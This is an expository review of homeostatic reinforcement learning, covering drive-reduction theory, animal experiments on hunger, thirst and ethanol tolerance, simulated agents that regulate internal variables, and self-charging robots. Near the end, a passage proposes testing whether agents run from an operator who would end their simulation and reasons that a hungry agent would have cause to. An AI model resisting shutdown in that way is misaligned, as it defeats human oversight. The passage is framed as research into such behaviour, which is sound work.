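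This would explain why Gilbert's rats kept drinking for weeks, but not why they drank an average of 47 percent more saccharin solution when food was restricted, because the bonus doesn't depend on hunger. An uncorrected overestimate would explain the increase, since a hungrier animal expects more benefit from the same apparent meal. But it gives a well-fed animal no reason to drink, and the rats drank about twice as much saccharin solution as water even when they had plenty of food. Both mechanisms seem necessary to explain Gilbert's results.

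Misjudging the food also has a different effect from misreading the body. If the drive is the squared deficit, an agent eats whenever its deficit is larger than K̂/2, half its estimate of the meal's size. Suppose a meal of 2 units tastes like 3. At a deficit of 4, the agent gets a reward of 15 instead of 12, so the food is more attractive, but the agent stops eating once its deficit falls to 1.5, whereas an agent with an accurate estimate would continue down to 1. If the same meal tastes like only 1 unit, the agent eats at any deficit above 0.5 and can end up 1.5 units past its set point. In this model, then, a wrong estimate leads to overeating when the food has more energy than its taste suggests. The model needs the bonus to explain overeating of food that only tastes rich.

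Keramati and Gutkin base the bonus on experiments in which stimulating opioid receptors in the brain's reward system made animals eat more fatty food, and drugs that activate dopamine receptors made them eat long after they had met their energy needs. These results make it plausible that something other than need drives overeating, but they don't show that it adds a fixed amount to the reward.

### Money, lights and a predicted chill

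Hull's critics asked why anyone would work for money, or for a light that comes on before food, when neither reduces a drive by itself. Keramati and Gutkin answer that a reinforcement learning algorithm passes value back from an outcome to whatever predicts it. If a light comes on one step before a meal with a reward of 12, and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the light acquires a value of 10.8.

This works well for the light, but money is harder to explain, because people keep earning it when they have no pressing need. Yoshida and colleagues mention a proposal by Juechems and Summerfield that people set themselves financial goals, which act as set points. That might describe somebody who stops work after reaching a daily target. But if any goal can count as a set point, almost no behavior could contradict the theory.

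Hull's theory also had trouble explaining anticipation, because an animal that warms itself before it is cold moves away from its set point and so increases its drive. In 1980, Mansfield and Cunningham studied this kind of anticipation in rats. They gave each rat a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. The rats' temperature fell well below normal on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day, they presented the cue without the ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal because the rats had been warming up in advance to offset the chill. After four days of the cue without ethanol, this response had weakened, and the next ethanol injection again caused a larger drop in temperature.

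Keramati and Gutkin simulated the experiment with agents that could respond to the cue by warming up or doing nothing. The ethanol took effect an hour later in either case, and the reward for each choice was the discounted sum of the changes in drive over 24 hours. The agents learned to warm up because this kept their temperature closer to the set point overall. When no ethanol came, they overshot the set point, as the rats did.

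The match between the model and the rats' behavior shows that homeostatic reward is sufficient to produce that behavior. It doesn't show that the rats learned from reward, because a conditioned reflex would look the same. A better test would be whether rats learn to press a lever for warmth when they notice the cue. Mice given ethanol in chambers warm enough to offset its cooling effect did not become tolerant. This gives some support for the role of cooling, since the theory predicts that animals won't become tolerant without a temperature drop to correct.

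Cunningham and Hallett's *Taste cues control ethanol-induced conditioned taste avoidance but not conditioned tolerance* fits homeostatic reinforcement learning less well. Rats received one flavor before ethanol and another before saline, 16 times each. They became tolerant to the drop in body temperature that ethanol causes, and they learned to avoid the flavor that preceded ethanol, so they had linked the two. But the flavor had no effect on their tolerance. A general-purpose learning algorithm would use any cue that predicts the temperature drop, whereas these rats apparently used the flavor to decide what to drink and not to control their temperature.

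### Dopamine and need

Neurons in the ventral tegmental area, a region of the midbrain, release the chemical messenger dopamine in short bursts. Many neuroscientists interpret these bursts as a *reward prediction error*, the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. Reinforcement learning algorithms learn from the same quantity. If reward is drive reduction, a drink should cause a larger burst in an animal that needs it more.

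Duriez and colleagues tested a homeostatic reinforcement learning model against data on sodium appetite in rats. Rats normally avoid strong salt solutions, but they drink them eagerly when a drug has depleted their sodium. They like lithium chloride just as much, because it tastes similar, and mostly ignore potassium chloride. When depleted rats could choose between sodium chloride and potassium chloride, potassium chloride made up about 10 percent of what they drank. The researchers tuned their model to match this one behavioral result, and the tuned agents then reproduced dopamine measurements that hadn't been used in the tuning. Sodium caused a larger dopamine response in the first five infusions than in the last five, and lithium caused a response while potassium didn't.

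The agreement is encouraging, but the test was not very demanding. Some of the data came from only five rats, and the responses were scaled to the same starting value, so the comparison tested only their relative sizes. The model also assumes that inexperienced rats can't tell sodium from lithium. A more distinctive prediction is that an animal drinking both will come to value the taste at about half of sodium's true value, because about half of its drinks don't help. With lithium alone, the simulated animals learned to stop drinking. This would be difficult to test in real rats, because lithium chloride makes them ill.

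Grove and colleagues looked for a signal of water's actual effect on the body. They let thirsty mice drink for five minutes and then took the water away. About 22 percent of the dopamine neurons they recorded became active while the mice licked. A second wave of activity, involving 39 percent of the neurons, began about ten minutes after the mice started drinking. Water infused into the stomach also caused a delayed response, while drinking salty water did not. The activity followed the concentration of the blood, which falls as water is absorbed.

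The second wave was necessary for learning. When Grove and colleagues repeated their flavor experiment with only ten minutes of drinking per session, and silenced the dopamine neurons after removing the bottle, the mice no longer learned which flavor came with water. The learning rule of Duriez and colleagues compares the same two quantities, an estimate based on taste and a later signal of the true effect. It is still unknown whether the brain subtracts one from the other, as the rule does.

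Grove and colleagues also switched on neurons that cause thirst in mice that weren't thirsty. This alone hardly affected the dopamine neurons, but it strengthened their response to water. *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger* (2025) reports that real and artificially induced hunger control the dopamine response to cues that predict food, and that this control is specific to the need. Both results fit a reward that depends on need and outcome together. Drive reduction also implies that a sudden increase in thirst should be punishing, and the review *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* reports that animals do find stimulation of thirst neurons unpleasant. The dopamine neurons' weak response to this stimulation is therefore puzzling, but the punishment may be signaled elsewhere in the brain.

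Grove and colleagues also found that the strength of a neuron's response to water in the body did not predict the strength of its response to nutrients. This fits poorly with a theory that has a single drive. The brain may combine these signals later, but at this stage it keeps hunger and thirst separate.

### Hunger against danger

If all of an animal's needs fed into one survival motive, the animal would weigh hunger and the fear of predators together. *Toggling between food-seeking and self-preservation behaviors via hypothalamic response networks* (De Araujo Salgado, Li and colleagues, 2023) studied mice that had to look for food under threat from a predator. The mice sought and ate less food as the threat increased, and hungrier mice took more risks.

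The researchers traced part of this to two groups of cells in the hypothalamus: cells that respond to danger, and AgRP neurons, which become active in hunger and promote eating. Both the presence of a predator and direct manipulation of the danger-responsive cells suppressed the AgRP neurons. Conversely, a greater need for calories increased food-seeking under threat through the AgRP neurons' connections to other brain regions.

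Keramati and Gutkin's formula can imitate the behavior if danger counts as a deviation from a set point, because danger then makes food less rewarding, just as thirst does. But the formula lowers only the reward for eating and leaves hunger unchanged, whereas in the mice the hunger signal itself fell. A predator is also outside the body, so a mouse can be in perfect physiological condition until the moment it is caught, and its drive doesn't reflect the danger.

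Other experiments have found more such connections. *Lateral hypothalamic glutamatergic inputs to VTA glutamatergic neurons mediate prioritization* (2024) describes a separate pathway that responds to the presence of a rat, a natural predator of mice. Activating this pathway disrupts feeding in hungry mice. In *Hypothalamic POMC Neurons Gate the Fear-Feeding Trade-Off*, Miralpeix, Eraso-Pichot and colleagues (2026) found that activating another group of neurons suppressed feeding in fasted mice during a threat they had learned to recognize. Hunger can in turn suppress some signals but not others. The Transmitter reports that hungry mice spent less time licking an inflamed paw, while their reactions to brief pain from heat or pressure didn't change.

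These results look more like several systems that inhibit one another than a single motive to survive. Natural selection could have tuned the connections between these systems so that the animal usually does what keeps it alive, without any part of its brain representing survival as a goal. The "self-preservation" in the title of de Araujo Salgado and colleagues' paper means avoiding predators, which is closest to termination avoidance, while looking for food is regulation. The mice had to trade one off against the other, so an animal that regulates its energy well is not necessarily good at avoiding death. The experiments also don't show that mice understand death, since they may only be responding to the sight or smell of a predator.

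### Curiosity, company and offspring

Keramati and Gutkin limit their theory to rewards that have a corresponding regulatory system in the body. They name novelty and social contact as rewards with no obvious regulatory system and leave both for future work.

Hunger influences curiosity. *Hunger modulates exploration through suppression of dopamine signaling* (2025) reports that AgRP neurons can raise or lower both how much mice explore new objects and the dopamine signals that accompany exploration. This doesn't show that curiosity is a need of its own. For that, researchers would have to find a level of novelty that animals return to after having too much or too little.

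The case for social contact is stronger. Yoshida and colleagues cite recent evidence that circuits in the hypothalamus track an animal's social state and pass it on to the dopamine system, much as they do for thirst. In *Complementary lateral hypothalamic populations resist hunger pressure*, Petzold, van den Munkhof and colleagues (2023) identified two groups of neurons that guide mice in choosing between food and social contact as they get hungrier. A designer could add a social variable to the drive function without changing the mathematics, though its set point would be much harder to measure than a body temperature.

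Parental care is the most difficult of the three. Hunger can override it. *Hungry Brain Rewrites Emotional Priorities*, from Neuroscience News, reports that female mice became aggressive toward pups when hungry, though only at certain stages of their hormonal cycle. But parents also go hungry or die for their young, and no drive function defined only on the parent's own body can make that the best choice. Keramati and Gutkin accept this and suggest that physiological stability may itself be a means to reproduction, in which case evolution would sometimes favor giving up stability.

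## Experiments with simulated agents

Researchers write a simulated agent's set points and reward into the program, whereas they can only infer an animal's from its behavior. They can also remove one of these from the program to see what changes. To test a theory about survival, they can run thousands of simulations in which the agent dies.

### Learning about danger from mild cases

An agent that learns by trial and error has to try an action to find out that it is bad, which is a problem if the action leads to a state that the body can't survive. Keramati and Gutkin tested whether their agent could avoid such states without ever visiting them. The agent had one internal variable, which started 30 units from its set point of 0. On each trial the agent could raise or lower the variable by one unit, and its reward was the fall in drive. At first it had no information about either action, so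 it chose between them at random.

Keramati and Gutkin simulated one agent for a million trials, and its internal state never deviated from the setpoint by more than 40. They also ran 100,000 agents for 1,500 trials each, and the largest deviation was 61. The agents still stayed within bounds when the researchers changed the starting point, the exponents of the drive function, the amount of exploration or the discount factor.

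In Keramati and Gutkin's explanation, the chance that an agent keeps choosing the same action halves with every repetition. An agent has a 1 in 1,024 chance of taking ten outward steps in a row, so it will usually turn back before it gets far. When it returns to a state, it is less likely to step outward again because it was punished for doing so before. If the drive is the squared deviation, for example, a step from 30 to 31 gives a reward of −61.

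The punishments matter much more than the coin tosses, because an agent can drift far without an unbroken run of outward steps. If all the agents had kept choosing at random for 1,500 trials, about 40 percent would have gone past 61 at some point, but none did in the simulation.

The agents stayed within bounds even with γ = 1, which is surprising because without discounting, the reward for returning can cancel the punishment for any detour. A likely reason is that every action starts with a value of zero, so the punishment for an outward step lowers that step's value before the agent has learned about the reward for returning.

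The result depends on small steps that the agent can undo. Each step outward is slightly worse than the last, so the agent learns about danger from mild cases. If one of the two actions instead raised the variable by 40 units and anything above 60 was fatal, half of the agents would choose that action on the first trial and die without an earlier punishment to learn from. Small steps are also not enough if the body keeps changing after the agent stops acting. For example, the warehouse robot's motor heats up for two more steps after the command to stop.

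The program also did not simulate death. An agent at 61 kept running, so whether the agents "survived" depends on where the limit would be set. All 100,000 would have survived with a limit of 65, but at least one would have died with a limit of 50.

In another simulation, Keramati and Gutkin compared their agent with a simple feedback controller that pressed a lever whenever its internal level fell below the set point. Each press delivered 1 gram of a substance in the first hour and 0.125 grams in the second. When the dose dropped, the controller switched directly from a slow, steady rate of pressing to a fast one. The learning agent waited as long as usual after its last large dose, pressed, and received too small a dose. It then pressed rapidly before settling into a steady rate. However, the two also had different goals. The controller's was to stay above the set point and the learning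 agent's was to stay close to it, so the learning agent had a larger shortfall to make up. A burst of pressing in real animals would therefore be weak evidence that they learn from drive reduction.

### Walking to food

Keramati and Gutkin's first agent could change its internal variable directly, which few bodies can do. *Deep reinforcement learning*, which uses neural networks with many layers to choose actions or estimate their value, can train agents that have to move their own limbs to reach food. In *Emergence of integrated behaviors through direct optimization for homeostasis* (Yoshida and colleagues, 2024), an agent learned to walk, navigate and forage from a reward based only on information from inside its body. It received no reward for moving forward, but learned to walk because walking led to food.

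The reward in this line of work isn't purely homeostatic, though. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2021 version of the experiment in which Yoshida and colleagues compared the forms of homeostatic reward. In that version, the reward also included a penalty based on the agent's sense of its own posture and movement.

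The agent in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* is a simulated four-legged animal with eight motorized joints, in a walled arena with ten red and ten blue balls of food. Its two internal variables are nutrient levels, one for each color of food. Both have a set point of 0, and the agent dies if either goes above 1 or below −1. At each 0.05-second step, the agent receives 27 numbers about its posture and movement, 40 about the direction and distance of food, and its two nutrient levels, then chooses a torque for each joint.

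Each nutrient falls by 0.00015 per step, and a ball of the right color raises it by 0.1. An agent that starts at the set point and never eats therefore starves after about 6,700 steps, or five and a half minutes. To keep its nutrients steady, it has to eat a ball of each color about every 33 seconds.

The reward is 100 times the fall in the squared distance from the set point, minus small penalties for leaning over and for using the motors. A ball of food that reduces a deficit from 0.5 to 0.4 adds 9 points. Running all eight joints at a torque of 1 subtracts only 0.004 points per step, so a hungry agent can still gain from a long walk to food. But a ball that removes a deficit of 0.1 adds just 1 point, which 250 such steps would cancel. An agent that is nearly full may therefore do best by standing still until it is hungrier.

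Homeostatic agents can learn to do more than forage. In *Unexpected Capability of Homeostasis for Open-ended Learning*, an agent in the survival game Crafter learned to find food, collect water, attack enemies and build shelters.

### Comparing the agents with animals

The nutrition model tested whether homeostatic agents eat like real animals over long periods. Biologists test animals by offering them a single food with a fixed ratio of nutrients. If the ratio is wrong, the animal has to eat too much of one nutrient, too little of another, or some of both.

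Suppose an animal needs 10 units each of protein and carbohydrate, and its only food contains twice as much carbohydrate as protein. Biologists have described three patterns of compromise:

| Pattern | Rule | Carbohydrate eaten | Protein eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest distance | Get as near to the target as possible | 12 | 6 |
| Equal distance | Make the excess of one equal the shortage of the other | 13.3 | 6.7 |
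| No interaction | Meet the target for one nutrient (here protein) and ignore the other | 20 | 10 |

The researchers produced all three patterns with the same reward and learning algorithm by changing only the agent's body. When both nutrients fell at a constant rate, the agents followed the closest-distance pattern. When the body could convert a surplus of one nutrient into the other, they followed the equal-distance pattern. When one nutrient stayed at its set point whatever the agent ate, they followed the no-interaction pattern. The curves resembled those biologists had measured in locusts. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning explains foraging strategies* (Arikawa, Yoshida and colleagues, 2023), a short precursor to this work, notes that solitary insects show the closest-distance pattern and gregarious ones the equal-distance pattern.

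These simulations are good evidence that one reward can produce several feeding patterns. They are weaker evidence that animals use it, because the researchers chose each metabolism to produce its feeding pattern, and holding one nutrient at its set point is mathematically the same as leaving it out of the reward. The agents also made an error that the theory doesn't predict. When the food was mostly red nutrient, agents with the simple metabolism ate far too much of it. The researchers suggest that the agents had learned in training that blue balls correct a shortage of blue nutrient. In the test, balls of both colors had the same contents, so an agent short of blue nutrient kept eating blue balls that gave it mostly red. Rats make a similar mistake with saccharin, where the misleading cue is taste rather than color.

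The researchers then kept the simple metabolism and changed each nutrient's weight in the drive. As the weight on blue rose from 1 to 16 times the weight on red, the agents moved gradually from the closest-distance pattern toward the no-interaction pattern, and their red levels strayed further from the set point. A designer could therefore predict roughly from the weights how a robot will trade off charge against motor temperature.

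The change can also be sudden. Ciceri, Kelemen and Sprekeler (2025), in *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control*, computed the best behavior for simulated foragers that had to minimize their distance from the set points and the effort of moving. When resources were sparse, the foragers stocked up on one before setting off for another. Moving a set point could make them switch suddenly to a different behavior in the same environment. Uneven priorities can also do more damage than they did in the nutrition model. In *Gradual proactive regulation of body state by reinforcement learning of homeostasis*, several internal variables shared the same control signals. When their priorities were uneven, a deviation in one variable spread to the others, and the system failed to return to its ideal state.

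### Agents that learn how their bodies work

Unlike the agents in the nutrition model, the continuous-time agents of Laurencon and colleagues had to predict their nutrient levels. In the 2021 version, an agent in a square arena had to visit four places, each with a different resource. It could walk, run, turn, eat or sleep. Movement tired its muscles, time awake made it sleepy, and too much fatigue or sleepiness left it unable to move. The agent started with a formula for its drive but no information about how its body worked. One neural network learned to predict how its body and position would change after each action, and another learned to estimate its total future drive. The agent usually chose the action with the best predicted outcome and sometimes acted at random.

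For this version, the researchers presented maps of the second network's estimates as evidence. When they set one resource in the agent's body to zero, the network predicted a lower future drive near the place that supplied that resource. The network had therefore learned where each resource was, but the maps don't show how well the agent regulated its internal variables.

The 2024 version reports the internal levels directly. The agent started with very little of two resources, whose set points were 1 and 2. Both levels fell below zero while the agent explored, but after about 3,000 steps neither fell below 1 again. The first resource's level came close to its set point in the 6,000-step run, and the second's did so in the 8,000-step run. Both were still close in the 14,000-step run.

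These results show that an agent can learn to regulate a body that it initially knows nothing about. They don't show how efficiently it learns, because neither version included a comparison with another agent, even one that moved at random. The 2024 agent also recovered from a negative amount of a resource, which Laurencon and colleagues call a "shock state". If reaching zero had been lethal, the body would have died before the agent had learned anything.

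### One learner for each need

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, gave each of an agent's needs its own learner, whereas most homeostatic agents learn from one reward that combines all their needs. The agent could move in four directions on a grid with a different resource near each corner, and it saw only the squares around it. Each of its four internal variables started at 0.5, had a set point of 5, fell by 0.004 per step and rose with the amount of its resource at the agent's location. The agent did all its learning in a single run of 30,000 steps, and it could not die.

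The comparison agent had one network, which estimated the future reward of each move. The agent's reward was the fall in a joint drive with n = 4 and m = 2. The modular agent had four smaller networks, with about as many parameters in total as the single network. All four received the same observations, but each got a reward only for its own variable. The modular agent chose the move with the highest sum of the four networks' estimates.

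The single network regulated itself better if it first had a long period of mostly random moves. With almost no random moves, the modular agent did at least as well as the best single networks. Dulberg and colleagues attribute this to the competition between needs. When thirst determines the agent's moves, the agent reaches places that the food network wouldn't have led it to, and the food network learns about them without extra random moves. The modular agent also reached stable levels sooner, whereas the single network overshot its set points at first.

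Halfway through another run, the researchers fixed one variable at 20, a level that neither agent had experienced. The modular agent kept the other three variables near their set points. The single network got worse at controlling them and did not clearly recover.

Dulberg and colleagues see this as evidence that separate learners are more robust, but the reward formula may explain much of the result. A variable fixed at 20 is 15 units from its set point. With n = 4 and m = 2, closing a deficit of 1 in another variable then reduces the joint drive by only about 0.002, compared with 1 if all the other variables are at their set points. The single network therefore lost nearly all its reward for looking after the other needs, while the modular agent still earned a reward of 1 for closing the same deficit. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could give the single network a drive with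 m = 1, which adds up the needs without taking a root. If the network then coped with the fixed variable, the reward formula would explain its earlier failure.

Dulberg and colleagues developed the idea further in their 2023 paper, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds*. In their review, Yoshida and colleagues describe each agent in that paper as several independent sub-agents that compete when the agent selects an action. A similar division can appear without being built in. Ciceri and colleagues found that the best behavior of their foragers consisted of a few simple policies, each serving one need, and that the internal state determined which policy was active.

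### Attention to the most urgent need

An agent with poor internal sensors has to decide which need to measure carefully, as well as which to satisfy. In the foraging experiment by Grimbly and colleagues, sharpening the sensor for the most urgent need more than doubled average survival. The agent could move in four directions or stay still. Its internal variables were hunger, thirst and lack of air, and a fourth sensor, included as a control, always gave the same reading. The hunger and thirst variables started at 5 and fell by 1 at each step, and the agent died if either reached 0. The agent used active inference, so it preferred full levels instead of receiving a reward.

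Results varied widely between layouts of the grid. On the five easiest layouts, attention raised survival by 29 percentage points, to 69.6 percent. On the medium ones, the agent without attention never survived. On the hardest, no agent survived, probably because the farther resource was six squares from the start and an agent that loses a level per step is dead after five steps. Even an agent that planned with a perfect model of the environment survived in about 66 percent of trials overall.

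To test whether attention had to shift with need, the researchers also ran an agent that always sharpened its hunger sensor. On easy layouts, where hunger was usually the most urgent need, both this agent and the one that could shift its attention survived 83 percent of the time. When the researchers made hunger and thirst alternate as the most urgent need, the agent that could shift its attention did better by 23.5 percentage points. A warehouse robot whose most urgent need is always its battery would therefore gain little from shifting attention and could use a better battery gauge instead.

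Attention helped less when the environment was unreliable. In one version, food could turn to poison as the agent stepped onto it. When the chance of this was 2 percent per visit, the agent with attention survived 55.7 percent of trials and the agent without it survived 22.2 percent. At 10 percent, the survival rates were 8.4 and 4.3 percent.

### A classifier that changes its own learning rate

In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) tried to make a program depend on its own accuracy. The program was a neural network that learned to recognize handwritten digits, and its internal variable was its *learning rate*, which determines how much it changes after each example. Images it recognized as 5 to 9 could raise the rate, and those it recognized as 0 to 4 could lower it.

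After every 100 images, the network could accept or reject the effect of the latest one. For example, if its learning rate was 0.005 and it recognized a 7, the program simulated training on the last 100 images at 0.005 and at 0.0055, then measured how well each version classified those images. If the higher rate gave better results, the network adopted it.

Man and colleagues made the task harder by swapping the labels of two randomly chosen digits, so that every image of a 0 might now count as a 9. They compared the self-adjusting network with one whose learning rate stayed fixed and one whose rate changed at random. Without swaps, the fixed-rate network was the most accurate, and the self-adjusting network was only slightly worse up to about 10 swaps per pass through the data. At 500 swaps per pass, about one for every 100 images, the fixed-rate network became barely more accurate than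 guessing, while the self-adjusting network kept improving. The random-rate network's accuracy varied widely between runs. The researchers found the same pattern with pictures of clothing.

Another experiment alternated calm periods with periods of frequent swaps. The self-adjusting network quickly raised its learning rate when the swaps began but hardly lowered it afterward. One possible reason is that the program tested each rate on the images it had just used for training, which favors fast learning.

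The paper attributes the network's success to its vulnerability, because a network that misreads a digit can mispredict the digit's effect on it. But in the published pseudocode, an image's effect depends on the label that the network *predicts*, and the learning rate changes only by the amount that the program has already simulated. If the network mistakes a 7 for a 2, the program simulates a lower rate instead of a higher one. The mistake can make the network miss a chance to improve, but it can't make the digit's effect differ from the predicted one.

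A simpler explanation is that the network did well because it could adjust its learning rate, whatever the digits meant. A researcher could test this with a network that tries both a higher and a lower rate after every 100 images and ignores the digits' effects. A researcher could also test a network with its rate fixed at the level where the self-adjusting network's rate settled under 500 swaps. Man and colleagues did neither, and they acknowledge that they didn't compare their method with standard ones such as Adam, which adapts the size of each update. The abstract of a later version of *Need is All You Need* makes the more cautious claim that vulnerability "can confer some benefits".

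### Removing the internal state

The clearest test of what an internal variable contributes is to remove it, which machine-learning researchers call an *ablation*. If the reward no longer depends on the internal state, regulation should fail, because a full agent then gets as much reward for eating as a starving one. Laurencon and colleagues mention that Yoshida's group observed this in 2021 in agents that received a simple reward for capturing food. In the nutrition model, such an agent could die by eating eleven balls of the same color in quick succession.

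Cos, Canamero and colleagues (2013) found that how an agent's motivational state scaled its reward strongly influenced how well it adapted to environments with different distributions of resources.

A different test would remove the internal state from the agent's observations while the reward still depends on it, so the agent can't tell what it needs. The papers on the nutrition model, the continuous-time agents and the modular agent report no such test. For the nutrition model, a rough calculation suggests that many agents would die before the end of a full run of 60,000 steps. An agent needs about 90 balls of each color over that time. If it ate at the right average rate but at random moments, it would typically be nine or ten balls over or under by the end. Each ball changes a nutrient level by 0.1, so the error would be close to the lethal limit of 1. An agent with a clock could do better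 by eating on a schedule, because its nutrients always fall at the same rate, but the nutrition model's agents had no memory with which to keep time.

Two experiments varied the agent's information about its internal state without removing it. In Yoshida's (2025) three-arm experiment, every agent could read its current energy, and in the foraging experiment, even the agents without attention got a correct reading most of the time. Neither experiment tested how well an agent could manage with no information about its body.

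### What kind of self-preservation the experiments measured

| Experiment | Could the agent die? | Main measurement | Kind of self-preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keramati and Gutkin, avoiding extremes | No | Distance from the set point | Regulation |
| Nutrition model | Yes | Intake of each nutrient | Regulation |
| Laurencon and colleagues, both versions | No | Estimated future drive (2021), resource levels (2024) | Regulation |
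| Dulberg and colleagues | No | Distance from the set points | Regulation |
| Grimbly and colleagues | Yes | Share of trials survived | Termination avoidance |
| Yoshida, three arms | Yes | Survival time | Termination avoidance |
| Man and colleagues | No | Accuracy of classification | None directly |

The researchers could have used the nutrition model to measure termination avoidance, but they left the agents that died out of their comparison of feeding patterns. Man and colleagues write that the object of their network's task "is simply to keep playing the game", but nothing the network did could end the game.

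Survival rates are also an imperfect measure of termination avoidance. In the experiments by Grimbly and colleagues and by Yoshida, an agent died only when an internal variable left its range, so an agent that regulated its variables well would survive even if it placed no value on avoiding death. A better test would include something that kills the agent without first affecting its internal variables, such as the loading dock in the warehouse. The poison in Yoshida's 2016 experiment came close, because it did not affect the agent's battery level.

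None of these experiments tested shutdown resistance. Dulberg and colleagues fixed a variable in their agents at 20, but the agents had no action that could prevent or undo this. The agent in Crafter learned to attack enemies, but these were dangers to its body in the game and did not represent people trying to switch it off.

The nutrition model would be a convenient place to start. A researcher could add an operator who walks toward the agent and ends the simulation on contact, then measure how often the agent runs away when hungry and when full. Under the preference rule, a hungry agent that expects to eat soon would have a reason to run away, but an agent at its set point would not.

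## Robots that manage their own charge and heat

A burnt-out motor on a physical robot has to be repaired, so designers have rarely left charge and temperature to trial and error alone. Some give the robot a fixed threshold, such as recharging when the battery falls below 20 percent. Others impose a constraint that no action may break, or reduce the reward when a motor heats up.

### Working and refueling

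In the late 1940s, Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, built some of the first robots that recharged themselves. His two "tortoises", Elmer and Elsie, drove toward moderate light and turned away from bright light. Their hutch contained a charger and a bright lamp, which repelled a tortoise with a full battery. As the battery ran down, the tortoise's light sensor became less sensitive, so the lamp stopped repelling it and it drove in to charge. The tortoises had no battery gauge or stored set point. Walter had arranged the circuit and the lamp so that the falling voltage directly changed their steering and led them to the charger.

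In *Basic Cycles, Utility and Opportunism in Self-Sufficient Robots* (1997), David McFarland and Emmet Spier described a robot's routine as a cycle of working, looking for fuel and refueling. The robot is self-sufficient if it can keep repeating this cycle without falling into an energy deficit it can't recover from. Time spent refueling limits how much it can work. A robot that works for two hours and then charges for 90 minutes spends 57 percent of its time working. If it could swap its battery in three minutes, it would spend 98 percent. In 2025, the Chinese company UBTECH demonstrated the Walker S2, a humanoid that swaps its own battery in about that time. The robot still has to stop work early enough to reach the battery station.

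A fixed charging threshold works badly when the robot's distance from the charger varies. Suppose the warehouse robot uses 1 percent of its charge for every 20 meters. If it is 400 meters from the charger when its charge falls to 20 percent, it will arrive with an empty battery. If it is 20 meters away, it will arrive with 19 percent and could have delivered another parcel first.

McFarland and Spier also studied robots with two needs, using a rule that scores each need by multiplying its deficit by the strength of the cue for the resource that would reduce it. A robot with an energy deficit of 6 and a weak energy cue of 2 scores 12 for energy. If it also has a deficit of 4 in another resource, with a cue of 4, that need scores 16, so the robot goes for the nearer resource first. The rule makes the robot opportunistic, but a need with no cue scores zero however urgent it is.

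A robot that remembers where things are doesn't depend on cues in this way. In *An Architecture for Behavior-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Konidaris and Hayes had a mobile robot forage for pucks. It built a map of connected places as it moved, and learned the value of its choices on that map. The map had few enough places for the robot to learn in real time.

### CogSis and the charger in a hot place

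*Cognitively-inspired homeostatic architecture can balance conflicting needs in robots* (Stovold, O'Keefe and Timmis, 2018) compares a fixed threshold with a more flexible decision rule on a small wheeled robot. The robot's system, CogSis, first learns how each colored lamp in the arena affects the robot. If charge rises while the robot's color sensor detects blue, CogSis stores a link between charge and blue. When the robot later needs charge, CogSis retrieves blue and the robot steers toward it.

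CogSis determines what the robot needs by simulating a flock of virtual agents. The flock moves through a virtual space with two attractors, one for charge and one for temperature, and the pull of each depends on the sensor readings. Each agent keeps its distance from its neighbors, responds to the attractors, and heads for a point some way ahead in the flock's average direction. It updates this point only every 25 time steps, which gives the flock some momentum. When enough agents have gathered at an attractor, CogSis signals the corresponding need.

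The program simulated both charge and temperature. It raised the charge when the robot was under the charging lamp and lowered it elsewhere. The charge was simulated because data might have been lost if a real battery had run flat. The experiment therefore tested the robot's decisions and navigation, but not whether it could cope with a real battery.

In the first test, the robot had to warm itself under a red lamp and charge under a blue one at the other end of the arena. Four of six runs with CogSis lasted 29 minutes, when the camera stopped recording. The other two lasted 2.5 and 6 minutes. With a fixed threshold, all six runs ended within 10 minutes. (The published table has these columns the wrong way round, judging by the text.)

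For the second test, Stovold and colleagues put the charger under a single hot lamp and made overheating fatal. In each time step, the robot gained 0.3 units of charge and 1.3 units of temperature under the lamp, and lost 0.1 units of charge and 0.8 units of temperature away from it. Over a long run, it therefore had to spend 25 to 38 percent of its time under the lamp to avoid running out of charge or overheating. In preliminary trials with the rates from the first test, the range was 11 to 22 percent, and no robot lasted 2.5 minutes. With the new rates, CogSis failed in one of 13 runs and the fixed thresholds failed in six.

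CogSis clearly did better, but the threshold controller was a weak baseline. As described, it signalled a need for charge only while the level was below 2.5, on a scale that went up to 15, so the robot could leave the charger with almost no reserve. The flock's momentum may have kept the CogSis robot at the charger for longer. An ordinary controller with two thresholds, one to start charging at 2.5 and another to stop at 10, might have done as well without a flock, but Stovold and colleagues didn't test one.

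### Needs that compete

Robots with more needs than this often choose between them by letting the needs compete. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* describes several robots in which each need has a drive D and an activation level L. Below L, the drive has no effect. Above it, the robot's motivation is

M = D + w

where w is the strength of a relevant stimulus. With L = 10, a robot whose need for company is 8 ignores a visitor worth 20 points. If the need rises to 12, the motivation jumps to 32. Because the formula adds the two quantities instead of multiplying them, a strong need can also send the robot looking for something it hasn't sensed yet.

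In *A Bio-Inspired Dopamine Model for Robots with Autonomous Decision-Making*, the social robot Mini has deficits such as hunger, thirst, boredom and fatigue. After training in simulation, the real robot kept its "well-being" at around 90 out of 100. It couldn't reach 100 because it could reduce only one deficit at a time while the others grew. Mini doesn't eat or drink, so at least some of these deficits are only numbers in a program. They can be used to test how well the robot schedules its behavior, but failing to reduce them doesn't affect its body.

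According to *Drive competition underlies effective allostatic orchestration* (2022), Sanchez-Fibla and colleagues built the first model of a robot with competing needs in 2010 and ran it on simulated and physical robots. The robots had a need for security, which they satisfied in one corner of an arena, and a need for arousal, which they satisfied in the center. They moved much like rats in an open space, keeping to the walls with occasional trips across the middle. But the program calculated both internal variables directly from the robot's position, so they only described where it was.

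The 2022 model gave each variable its own dynamics and let the drives inhibit one another, so the strongest drive suppressed the rest. In simulation, an agent with this model followed a warm area as it shrank and moved away from the agent's source of water. The paper calls this allostasis because the agent ranks its needs by urgency and opportunity. This use of the term is broader than acting on a predicted need, and the ranking doesn't involve a forecast.

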